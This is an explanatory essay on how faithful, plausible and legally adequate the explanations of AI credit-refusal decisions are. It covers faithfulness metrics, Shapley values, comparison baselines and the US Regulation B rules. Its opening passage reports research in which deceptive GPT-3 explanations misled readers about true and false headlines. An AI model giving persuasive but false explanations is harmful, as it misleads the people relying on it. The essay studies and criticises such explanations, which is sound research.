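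A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, more easily misled by deceptive explanations when the headline was false.

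Some of the deceptive explanations, however, were logically invalid, meaning that the label would not follow even if the explanation were true. These persuaded readers less than the valid ones when the headline was false, but the difference was not significant for true headlines. The applicant could likewise check whether the stated reason supports the decision if her letter read, "We refused you because you have made no recent credit applications, and frequent applications are a sign of risk." But this check would not help her with a letter that falsely gave a real late payment as the reason, because a late payment would be a logical reason to refuse her.

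Participants in the experiment could compare GPT-3's explanations of whether a headline was true with what they knew about the world. An applicant who is refused credit has much less to check the lender's reason against, because it concerns what happened inside the lender's system. The researchers also selected the explanations carefully, so the results show what persuasive false explanations can do, not how often a language model produces them.

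### Whether readers can recognize a faithful reason

One study does report that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to evaluate models that classified images of butterflies and chest X-rays. For each image, participants saw a heat map of the areas that had supposedly influenced the model and a score between 0 and 1 for how faithfully the map represented the model's behaviour. They then said how strongly they would recommend or reject the model. The researchers had invented the models, maps and scores so they could pair a sensible-looking map with a low score or an odd-looking one with a high score.

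With the X-rays, doctors cared mainly about whether the heat map covered the medically relevant area. A sensible map raised their recommendation by 1.81 points on a scale from −2 to 2 when the faithfulness score was high, and by 1.11 points when it was low. The score made a smaller difference, 0.82 points for sensible maps and 0.11 for odd ones, and neither effect was significant after correction for multiple tests. A loan officer may likewise trust any reason that matches his idea of a bad borrower.

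The evidence about laypeople is much thinner. A high score raised the students' recommendations on the X-rays by only 0.32 and 0.09 points, neither significantly. Only one of the four comparisons that tested whether the score mattered to laypeople was significant, and it came from doctors judging the sex of butterflies without any training. More importantly, nobody in the experiment had to work out whether an explanation was faithful, because the researchers supplied the score. One student relied on the score because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct," but the applicant gets no such score with her letter.

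Readers' approval therefore cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Readers can say whether an explanation makes sense to them and fits what they already believe, but an invented reason can do both. For example, every customer could approve of the clerk's letter that cited the applicant's late payment and card use instead of her scan.

### When plausibility is still worth measuring

Even so, plausibility is a popular way to evaluate explainable AI (XAI) methods. Researchers often measure it by how closely an explanation matches one that a person would give. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new methods. Of the 181 papers with quantitative tests, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. The article recommends against choosing or improving methods for their plausibility, because this makes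 explanations more convincing for wrong decisions as well as right ones. It cites an experiment with 47 law students in which misleading explanations increased trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

The article supports this with a theorem about people who decide whether to accept a system's advice. If explanations are equally plausible whether the system is right or wrong, the person and the system together cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose a model judges 80 percent of loans correctly and a loan officer 70 percent. If the officer accepts the model's advice half the time, regardless of whether it is right, and otherwise decides for himself, they will be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if he always accepted the advice.

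Now suppose that explanations of wrong decisions tend to look less plausible, so the officer accepts 90 percent of the model's correct decisions but only 30 percent of its mistakes. If he is still right about 70 percent of the cases he decides himself, the overall accuracy is

(0.80 × 0.90) + (0.22 × 0.70) = 0.874

The first term covers the correct decisions the officer accepts, and 0.22 is the share of cases in which he rejects the advice. Together, the officer and the model are now right about 87 percent of the time, more often than either alone. The theorem assumes that plausibility determines whether he accepts the advice. An officer who also phones the applicant has another way to catch mistakes, and might improve on the model even if its explanations didn't help.

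Plausibility is therefore worth measuring if it helps people tell good decisions from bad ones, provided someone has already checked that the explanations are faithful. An implausible reason can then be the most useful kind. Almost anyone would find "We refused you because you uploaded a scan" absurd, and this would alert the lender to a fault in its network. If the lender had chosen its explanation method for plausibility, it might never have seen that reason. The sentence is also easy to understand, so a reason can be intelligible without being plausible.

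The applicant's disbelief can also be useful. If she has never paid late, a letter that cites a late payment will seem implausible to her, and her objection gives the lender a reason to check whose payment it was.

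## Faithfulness: when a stated reason is the real one

A faithful letter gives the real reasons for a refusal, but "the model refused you because of X" can mean at least four things:

1. X was one of the model's inputs.
2. If X had been different, the decision would have been different.
3. X contributed more than any other feature to the gap between the applicant and a baseline.
4. The model represented X internally and used it to reach the decision.

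Each of these can be true while the next is false. The length of the applicant's credit history was an input to her score, but a longer history would have raised the score only to 195 points, so the lender would still have refused her.

Her use of credit affected the decision, since she would have scored 205 if she had used less than 30 percent of her limit. But if the baseline is her neighbour, who uses just as much of his credit, it contributed nothing, and her late payment accounts for the whole 35-point gap between them.

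Now suppose a neural network makes the decision and receives her card balance and credit limit as separate inputs. The lender groups the two under the heading "use of available credit", compares her with a typical approved customer, and finds that this heading contributed most to the decision. But the network may have learned to use only the balance, without ever dividing it by the limit, so that it has no internal measure of how much of her credit she uses. The letter would then wrongly lead her to think that a higher limit would help.

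### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an essay on language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility. They credited the distinction to earlier writers but complained that many researchers still confused the two. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on it when assessing whether a defendant will reoffend.

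Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people's opinions should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though the highlights never showed what had influenced the system.

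Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind existing tests, without necessarily endorsing them. One is that two models reason in the same way if they always make the same predictions. This is doubtful, because a simple program could store the decision for each possible set of answers to the points table's questions, then look up the applicant's set. It would agree with the table on every file without adding up points.

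Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar cases that get similar decisions, so its explanations of them should be similar too. Testing for this can expose an erratic explanation method, but it cannot show that a stable one is faithful. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the most stable explanation is one that never changes. A lender that gave every applicant the same reason would therefore get a perfect score for stability, whatever its real reasons were.

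The remaining assumption is that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This holds for a points table but often fails for boosted trees and neural networks.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that any explanation could match a complex model on every input, because a simplification loses information. They proposed grading how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. For example, a lender might find that its method usually identifies the right reasons for people with long credit files but often the wrong ones for those with short files. A method can be graded this way, but a specific statement in a letter, such as "Without the late payment, we would have approved you", is either true or false.

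### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers can treat a feature's attribution as a prediction of how much the output would change if that feature changed. Yeh and colleagues' *infidelity* measures how far these predictions miss:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here x is the applicant's file, f(x) is the model's output for it, φ is the list of attributions and I is a change to the file. I · φ is the change in output that the attributions predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. E is the average over a chosen set of changes to the file. Lower infidelity is better.

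Let the output be the number of points by which the applicant falls short of the maximum of 265, which is 95. Each entry in her file counts as 1 for her actual record and 0 for the best range. If the lender moves one feature at a time to its best range, her shortfall drops by 35 for payment history, 35 for use of credit, 25 for length of history and 0 for recent applications. Attributions of 35, 35, 25 and 0 predict this exactly, so their infidelity is 0. Attributions that blamed only the late payment, at 35 points, would miss by 35 for use of credit and by 25 for length of history. Their infidelity would be

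(0² + 35² + 25² + 0²) / 4 = 462.5

But suppose the lender makes only one change, moving all four features at once. Her shortfall then drops by 95, so any attributions that add up to 95 have an infidelity of 0, even if they assign all 95 points to her recent credit applications, for which she lost nothing. Yeh and colleagues proved that several existing methods, including Shapley values (a rule for dividing a total among contributors), each minimize infidelity for some choice of changes. Someone therefore has to decide which changes matter before using infidelity to judge which explanation is better.

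Other explanations only pick out part of the input, without giving numbers. For these, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures, in which R is the selected part and m is the probability the model gives to its original decision:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without R)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if the model's confidence drops sharply when the stated reasons are removed, which suggests that the model depended on them. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is the good result, because it means the model stays almost as confident when given only the stated reasons.

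DeYoung and colleagues used seven collections of texts to compare three ways of identifying the words that influenced a model's output. The first used attention weights, which the model uses to combine information from different words. The second used gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the input. The third, LIME, fits a simple surrogate model to the original model's outputs for altered versions of the text. LIME scored best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for six of the seven collections. Gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention for all seven, but attention had better sufficiency for five.

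Some of these differences were small. For one collection, words picked at random scored slightly better on comprehensiveness than words picked by attention. DeYoung and colleagues themselves called the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question".

### Naming one reason out of two

The two measures can disagree even when we know exactly how the system works. Suppose a lender looks only at late payments and heavy use of credit. It refuses an applicant who has both, but cites only the late payment in its letter. Let 1 stand for refusal and 0 for approval.

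| Lender's rule | Sufficiency of the late payment (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness of the late payment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone with either fault | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Refuse only people with both faults | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

If either fault is enough for refusal, the late payment alone still gets her refused, so its sufficiency is perfect. But its comprehensiveness is as bad as possible, because without the late payment she would still be refused for her use of credit. If the lender refuses only people with both faults, the late payment alone would not get her refused, but removing it would get her the loan, so both results are reversed.

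The applicant wants to know what would get her the loan, so comprehensiveness is closer to what she needs. If either fault is enough for a refusal and the letter names only the late payment, she may have it corrected and then be refused again. But comprehensiveness can mislead if the lender removes only one fault at a time. Neither removal would change the decision, so the lender might wrongly conclude that neither fault mattered. Sufficiency might be more useful to a court, which may ask whether the late payment alone was enough for a refusal under the lender's rules.

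Her refusal under the points table resembles the second rule. The late payment alone was not sufficient for refusal, because with it and the best range for everything else she would have scored 230. Removing it reverses the decision, because without it she would have scored 205. A letter that names both faults does well on both tests. With both faults and a long credit history she would still have been refused, with a score of 195. If she had had neither fault, she would have been approved with 240.

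### One requirement or several

Shanklin and colleagues describe tests of this kind as the result of three choices:

faithfulness = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

The comparisons ν are the altered inputs that the tester compares with the original. The assessment ℓ scores the model's response to each one, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines the scores into a single number. Comprehensiveness uses one comparison, the file without the stated reasons, and its score is the drop in the model's output, so there is nothing to aggregate. Infidelity can use many comparisons and averages their squared errors.

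Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing tests in this form and sorted them into three groups. The first group checks whether attributions predict changes in the output. The second checks whether disturbing the stated reasons changes the output. The third checks whether the stated reasons alone support the output, or whether disturbing everything else leaves the output unchanged.

They also built a model with four on/off features to show how much these choices matter. Its output is 20 when all the features are on. Switching off just one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one. They then compared three sets of attributions, each ranking a different pair of features highest.

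| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one test. Switching off feature 3 or feature 4 alone has little effect on the output, but switching off both lowers it by 19. A test that changes one feature at a time cannot detect this combined effect.

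Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single, incompletely specified requirement. An explanation must make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but a list of features leaves that claim unclear. "Late payment" could mean that the refusal depended on the late payment, or that the late payment was enough for a refusal. Once the claim is clear, there is a right answer about whether the explanation is faithful.

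Another view is that the tests measure different things under the same name. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and others in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and methods that ranked highest on one metric often ranked last on another. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests of language models' explanations disagreed, on average, in 48 percent of cases in one set of questions.

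These figures cannot show that the tests check different claims, because inaccurate tests of the same claim could also disagree that often. The lenders with two simple rules are better evidence. The tests disagree there even though the calculations contain no error, so they must be checking different claims. Both views are compatible with this, but they lead to different advice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. Shanklin and colleagues recommend first justifying which claim to test and which comparisons to use in the given setting. They try this on US credit notices and find good grounds for some choices but not for others.

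Their advice is more useful for the applicant's letter. If the letter says "Without the late payment, we would have approved you", the lender can check that claim directly, and a poor sufficiency score is no evidence against it. Reporting several metrics makes more sense for a researcher who does not know how people will use a method.

However, the unity that Shanklin and colleagues find depends partly on which tests they include. Their framework covers only tests that compare a model's outputs for different inputs, so it leaves out the claim that the model represented a feature internally and used it. They acknowledge that someone might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the reason it gives, and that this would be a rival standard of accuracy. Comparing outputs cannot test whether the model used a feature internally, whichever inputs are chosen. The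 program that looks up stored decisions would get the same results as the points table on every such test.

This difference would not matter to the applicant, because the program and the table give the same decision on every possible file, but it matters for a network that nobody can test on every file. If the lender knows that its network uses only the balance and ignores the limit, it can predict how the network will treat untested files. Researchers can investigate such claims by altering quantities inside the network, for example with causal abstraction.

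### True inputs and false impressions

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They examine text classifiers in which a selector picks some of the words and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues considered such systems faithful by design, because we know exactly which words the predictor received.

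But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words to highlight. For example, it could highlight words near the beginning of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. The predictor could then read the answer from the position of the words and ignore their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model to guess one system's decisions about film reviews from the pattern of highlights alone. It scored about 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They accept that this does not prove that the predictor used the pattern, and claim only that nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

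The selector might also pick a respectable reason for a decision it made on other grounds. Suppose one program decides to refuse the applicant because she uploaded a scan, then passes only her late payment to a second program, which refuses anyone who has paid late. The lender could truthfully say that the second program received only the late payment. The scan would still be the real reason, because if she had uploaded a digital file, the first program would have passed on something else. The lender can discover this only by changing the original application and rerunning both programs.

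Jacovi and Goldberg suggest completing the faithfulness requirement by asking what people will take an explanation to mean. A reader who sees highlighted words assumes that their meaning influenced the decision, so an explanation should highlight words only when that is true. This approach fits the refusal letter well, because most applicants will read "because of your late payment" as a claim about what made the difference, whatever the lender meant by it.

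### Correlated features and proxies

Correlated features can hide a real reason. Suppose a network receives both the number of late payments and the number of months since the last one. If the lender deletes the number of late payments, the months still reveal that there was one, and the network still refuses the applicant. Deleting only the months has no effect either. Both tests suggest that the late payment did not matter, even if it decided the case. Yeh and colleagues describe a similar problem with images, where removing scattered pixels loses little information because their neighbours remain, so they remove whole squares instead. The lender can likewise delete both entries together, but it first has to recognize that they carry the same information.

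*CID* (2025), which applies comprehensiveness and sufficiency to tabular data, notes that the model's predicted probability may rise and fall unevenly as researchers remove features one by one. It says this may be due to interactions between features, correlations or other non-linear behaviour in the model. An uneven result therefore does not prove that the explanation ranked the features incorrectly.

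Correlation also means that an applicant who acts to change one entry in her file may change others. The points table shows that the applicant would score 205 if she used less than 30 percent of her credit and everything else stayed the same. If she takes out another loan to pay off her card, she adds a recent credit application to her file. If that lowers her score by more than five points, the lender will refuse her again. The letter's claim about her file would still be faithful, but it would be poor advice unless it mentioned that everything else must stay the same.

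A proxy is a feature that stands in for something else. Suppose older people upload scans more often than younger people do, and the network refuses the applicant for uploading a scan. If the network reacts only to the file format, it has not refused her because of her age, since it would also refuse a young person with a scan but not an older person with a digital file. "Because you uploaded a scan" is then the faithful reason, even though the practice puts older people at a disadvantage and the lender may have to answer for that separately.

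The answer changes if the network combines the scan, the age of her oldest account and her email provider into an internal estimate of her age, and then refuses people whose estimate is high. The network then uses her age even though it isn't an input, so the lender can't test for this by editing her age in the file. A letter that listed the three inputs could be accurate about each of them and still leave out that the network combined them to estimate her age. Somebody would have to examine the network's internal workings to discover this, perhaps after noticing a pattern across many refusals.

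*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites experiments in which explanations with high faithfulness scores differed in how fair they made a model appear. A lender with several such explanations could be tempted to pick the one that does not mention a sensitive feature.

### Files that could not exist

To test a reason, the lender often has to give the model an unrealistic file. It might remove the applicant's credit history by setting its length to zero months, while the same file still shows a year of payments. The training data contained no such contradiction. If the model now approves her, the cause may be the contradiction and not the length of her history. Deleting words from a text can cause the same problem, because the remaining words may not form a sentence that anyone would write.

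Using realistic replacements helps, but the result then depends on the comparison group. The average history of all approved customers and the average history of those who only just passed are both realistic, but they may give different results.

The lender could instead retrain the model without her length of history, so that the missing entry no longer distorts its output. But this creates a new model, which might rely on the age of her oldest account instead and still refuse her. The lender would learn that it can predict repayment without that feature, but not whether the original network used it to refuse her. A points table avoids this problem because each answer is worth the same number of points in any file, even an impossible one.

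## Choosing the principal reasons for a refused loan

A points table shows how many points the applicant lost on each feature, but the lender still has to decide which features to name in its letter. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give their reasons for refusing credit. Congress added this requirement in 1976, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either give its reasons or tell her she has a right to ask for them.

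The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which set out how the bureau then read the rule, traces the requirement to two main aims. One was to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The other was to educate applicants, so they could improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. Both aims depend on the stated reasons being the real ones. Otherwise, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, a lender that refused someone because of a protected characteristic, such as race, could cite something innocuous.

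### Accurate, specific and short

Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing a loan and to indicate the "principal reason(s)". The lender cannot say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed its passing score. "You scored 170 points and needed 200" would not satisfy the rule on its own, even if it were true.

The CFPB's official interpretation of the rule is mostly about faithfulness. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender refused an applicant because of a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. It also may not cite missing information as a reason if it had enough data to decide and refused the applicant on other grounds.

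The interpretation gives the example of a system that scores the age of a car. If the car's age was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender must therefore give the faithful reason and may not substitute a more plausible one. By the same logic, the lender whose network refused the applicant because she uploaded a scan would have to tell her so.

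The interpretation does less to make explanations intelligible. It sets no maximum number of reasons, but says that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". It also lets the lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

The duty to include every principal reason can conflict with the advice to keep the list short. Suppose someone lost 20 points on each of five features and none on any other. A lender that named only four would leave out a reason as important as the ones it gave. The lender should name all five, because omitting a principal reason would break the rule, while keeping the list short is only advised.

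If a lender used a credit score in refusing a loan, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. These factors explain the score, and the lender must still explain the refusal separately. A letter could therefore list a short credit history as a key factor in the applicant's score and her use of credit as the reason for the refusal. Both statements could be accurate, but she would have to work out which one to act on.

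### Two comparisons that disagree

The interpretation describes two acceptable methods of selecting reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each feature with an average and picks the features where she falls furthest below it. One method uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the cutoff, and the other uses the average among all applicants. A lender may also use a different method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

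The two methods give the applicant different leading reasons.

| Feature | Her points | Average just above the cutoff | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 5 | 90 | 30 |
| Use of available credit | 35 | 55 | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 42 | 12 | 48 | 18 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 41 | −4 | 42 | −3 |
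| Total | 170 | 203 | 33 | 240 | 70 |

She falls furthest short on her use of credit when compared with people who only just passed, but on payment history when compared with all applicants. The people who only just passed average 65 points for payment history, and a record with no late payment earns 95, so many of them must have paid late too. Her late payment therefore hardly sets her apart from them, though it does set her apart from applicants in general.

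Both calculations are correct. In one, the shortfalls add up to the 33-point gap between her score and the average score just above the cutoff, and in the other, they add up to the 70-point gap between her score and the average of all applicants.

The choice of comparison group matters more if the lender names only two features. If the lender compares her with people just above the cutoff, it will name her use of credit and the length of her history. But a longer history alone would not have got her the loan, while a clean payment record would have. If the late payment was actually someone else's, the letter would give her no reason to check it. If the lender compares her with all applicants, it will name her payment history and use of credit, and a change in either would have got her the loan.

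The lender could name all three features where she falls short and still give fewer than four reasons. It could not name recent credit applications, since she did better than average on them by either method. The interpretation does not set an order for the reasons, but a reader may well assume that the first is the most important.

She could also mistake a shortfall for the number of points she needed to get the loan. Even if her use of credit had earned the average of 55 points, she would have scored 190 and the lender would still have refused her. The rule does not require the lender to tell her which group it compared her with or what that group's averages were.

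The lender can calculate the averages when it develops the scoring system or later, while using it. Suppose the people just above the cutoff now average 75 points for payment history and 45 for use of credit, with the other two averages unchanged. Their average total is still 203, but the applicant's shortfalls become 15, 10, 12 and −4, and payment history has the largest. A lender that uses old averages could therefore give her a different leading reason from one that updates them.

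### Dividing an effect that features share

With a points table, the lender can subtract one number from another. In boosted trees and neural networks, features can have joint effects, so the lender needs a rule for dividing those effects among the features. The usual choice is the *Shapley value*, from game theory.

To calculate it, the lender starts with a baseline file and replaces its entries with the applicant's, one feature at a time. It records how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every order in which it could replace the features, then averages the changes for each one. As a formula, the Shapley value of feature j is

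φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include j. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline. For a points table, every ordering gives the same answer, so each feature's Shapley value is the difference between the applicant's points and the baseline's for that feature.

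Suppose the lender adds a 20-point penalty to its table for anyone who both has a late payment and uses 80 percent or more of her credit. The applicant's score falls from 170 to 150. The baseline, a file with the best entry for every feature, scores 265.

| Order | Penalty points counted against payment history | Penalty points counted against use of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history first | 0 | 20 |
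| Use of credit first | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

Whichever of the two features is added second triggers the penalty, so averaging over the orders gives each feature half of it. Each feature also lowered her score by 35 points on its own, so its Shapley value is 45 points. These two values and the 25 points for her short history add up to the full gap of 115 points.

This is a reasonable way to divide the gap, but it could mislead her if it appeared in the letter. "Your late payment lowered your score by 45 points" suggests that without it she would have scored 195 and still been refused. In fact the whole penalty would have disappeared, and she would have passed with 205.

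Suppose the penalty applies to anyone with either fault, instead of only to people with both. She still scores 150, and each feature still has a Shapley value of 45. But without the late payment she would have scored only 185, because her use of credit would still have triggered the penalty. Correcting the late payment would therefore get her the loan under the original rule but not this one, even though the Shapley values are the same. The lender has to rerun her file with a change before telling her what that change would have achieved.

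An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of the applicant's and the baseline's entries, which is 64 outputs for six features and more than a million for twenty. Software for larger models, such as the widely used SHAP, therefore relies on shortcuts or approximations.

Retraining the model can also affect the results. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models on the records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training. The models were almost equally accurate, each with a 77.4 to 78.1 percent chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Lin and Wang ranked the variables in each model by their SHAP values across the whole dataset and found that the consistency of a variable's rank depended on its importance.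 Because the rankings cover the whole dataset, they do not show how often one applicant's reasons would change. The finding still suggests that a lender should check its reasons again after retraining a model, even if the new model is as accurate as the old one.

### Whose record to compare with hers

The Shapley method does not determine which baseline to use, and that choice can matter more than the arithmetic. For the simulated applicant whose leading reason changed with the comparison group, Sudjianto and Burakov used two groups of 50 people who had narrowly passed. They picked one group at random. For the other, they picked the people whose files most often ended up in the same final branches of the model's trees as hers, so this group resembled her in the features the model used. The table shows the Shapley values in log-odds of default, where a positive number counts against her.

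| Group of features | Random comparison group | Similar comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Card debt and limit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total gap (rounded) | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used 53 percent of their card limits on average, the same as she did, so her card use did not count against her in that comparison. Her missed payments did, because only 54 percent of that group had missed any. They accounted for more than the entire gap between her and the random group, because other features partly offset them. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments, but they used only 27 percent of their limits.

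Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because her leading reason changed so sharply, so she is not typical. But switching between the two kinds of comparison group changed the leading reason for 32 percent of the simulated refusals. Keeping the comparison groups fixed and replacing the model with the true formula that generated the defaults changed it for 7 percent. The choice of group mattered much more than the model's errors. The figures could differ in real lending, especially if a lender's model is less accurate than theirs.

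Comparing the applicant with people who have equally poor payment records may point her to something she can change, because it shows what they did differently. But it also makes her missed payments less prominent, since everyone in the group has them. If one of those payments was recorded by mistake, comparing her with a random group gives her a better chance of finding out. A lender could also calculate the reasons both ways and choose whichever is less embarrassing. Committing to a comparison group before seeing the results would make this harder.

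The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of her credit file counted against her when Sudjianto and Burakov used the random group. They had designed their simulation so that people with new credit files were less risky if they used a lot of their credit. A real applicant would be baffled to read that her credit history was too long. But if that were a principal reason for a refusal, the lender would have to disclose it, just as it would have to disclose the age of a car.

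The lender also cannot choose reasons by finding which features are most informative about the risk of default. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this separately. Suppose people whose files otherwise match the applicant's have a 10 percent chance of default, and information about her cards raises the estimate to 20 percent. Her odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, so the information is useful. But Sudjianto and Burakov stress that this is not a reason for a refusal, because it does not explain the gap between her score and a passing one. A feature can add little information about risk beyond the rest of the file and still lower the score substantially.

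### Fields that belong together

Some features cannot change independently. Use of credit is the balance divided by the limit, so Sudjianto and Burakov replace all three together. Their applicant owed $16,229 on a limit of $30,809, while the similar group had an average balance of $8,089 and an average limit of $29,493. If a lender put her balance into an average file from that group but left the other two entries alone, the file would show an impossible combination, with someone using 27 percent of her credit while owing 55 percent of her limit.

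Grouping the fields avoids these contradictions, but it gives the lender only a broad heading, and the rule requires a specific reason. From "card debt and limit", the applicant cannot tell whether her balance was too high or her limit too low. Her balance was about twice the group's average and her limit was about average, so "use of available credit" seems a fair description. Sudjianto and Burakov treat it only as a candidate, because the calculation for the grouped fields does not separate the three. They also warn that a lender generally cannot get the Shapley value of a group of fields by adding the values that standard software produces for each field.

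### What one bank's method leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed for selecting reasons. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure sorts related features into groups, uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved baseline, and names the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues ask which of these choices can be justified by the purpose and rules of credit notices.

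They see good reasons to use a baseline close to the cutoff. A refusal letter explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, so it makes sense to compare her with someone who met the standard. One of the two methods in the official interpretation makes this comparison, and applicants need to know where they fell short if the letter is to educate them. The bank's procedure allows such a baseline, but the researchers illustrated the procedure with a more favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature.

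They do not find the same support for splitting joint effects, though they do not call it unjustified. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to the short history and the card use, so a letter with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the card use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the record of card use was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

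The obvious alternative is to rank each factor by what would happen if it alone changed. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if an applicant has two faults and either is enough to trigger a penalty, neither would get any blame, because fixing one would leave the penalty in place. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values still has to explain why the Shapley method of dividing joint effects should decide which reasons applicants see.

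They count correcting errors among the purposes of a notice, and use that purpose to question the splitting of joint effects. But it can also weaken their case for a baseline near the cutoff. In the points table, comparing the applicant with that baseline ranked her late payment third, although removing it would have got her the loan. A lender could reduce both problems by checking which single changes would have reversed the decision and including them in its letter. If no single change would have been enough, it would need to test pairs as well.

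### The rule since 2025

The 2022 circular applied these duties to complex models. It said that a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the explanations' accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

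On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew the circular along with 66 other guidance documents. It said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). In its notice of withdrawal, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents.

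On the same day, the bureau withdrew a second circular, 2023-03, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. It concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for a lender to tick. The rule on these forms does not depend on the circular, because their official interpretation already states that ticking the closest reason is not enough if the lender used a different one. A lender that refused someone for uploading a scan would have to add that reason to the form instead of ticking a box for missing documents.

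The withdrawals therefore left the duty to give accurate reasons in place. They removed the bureau's explicit statement that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from this duty and that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations. A court could still reach the same conclusions from the regulation, which makes no exception for complex models. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* mentions a "Circular 2026-03" that repeats the duty, but this may be a mistake for the 2022 circular, which has almost the same number and subject.

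A change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it eliminates the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special-purpose credit programs. The effects test addressed practices that harm a protected group even when the lender does not intend to discriminate. According to NCLC, a consumer law organization, the test had been part of the regulation since 1977. Shanklin and colleagues note that the new rule keeps the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

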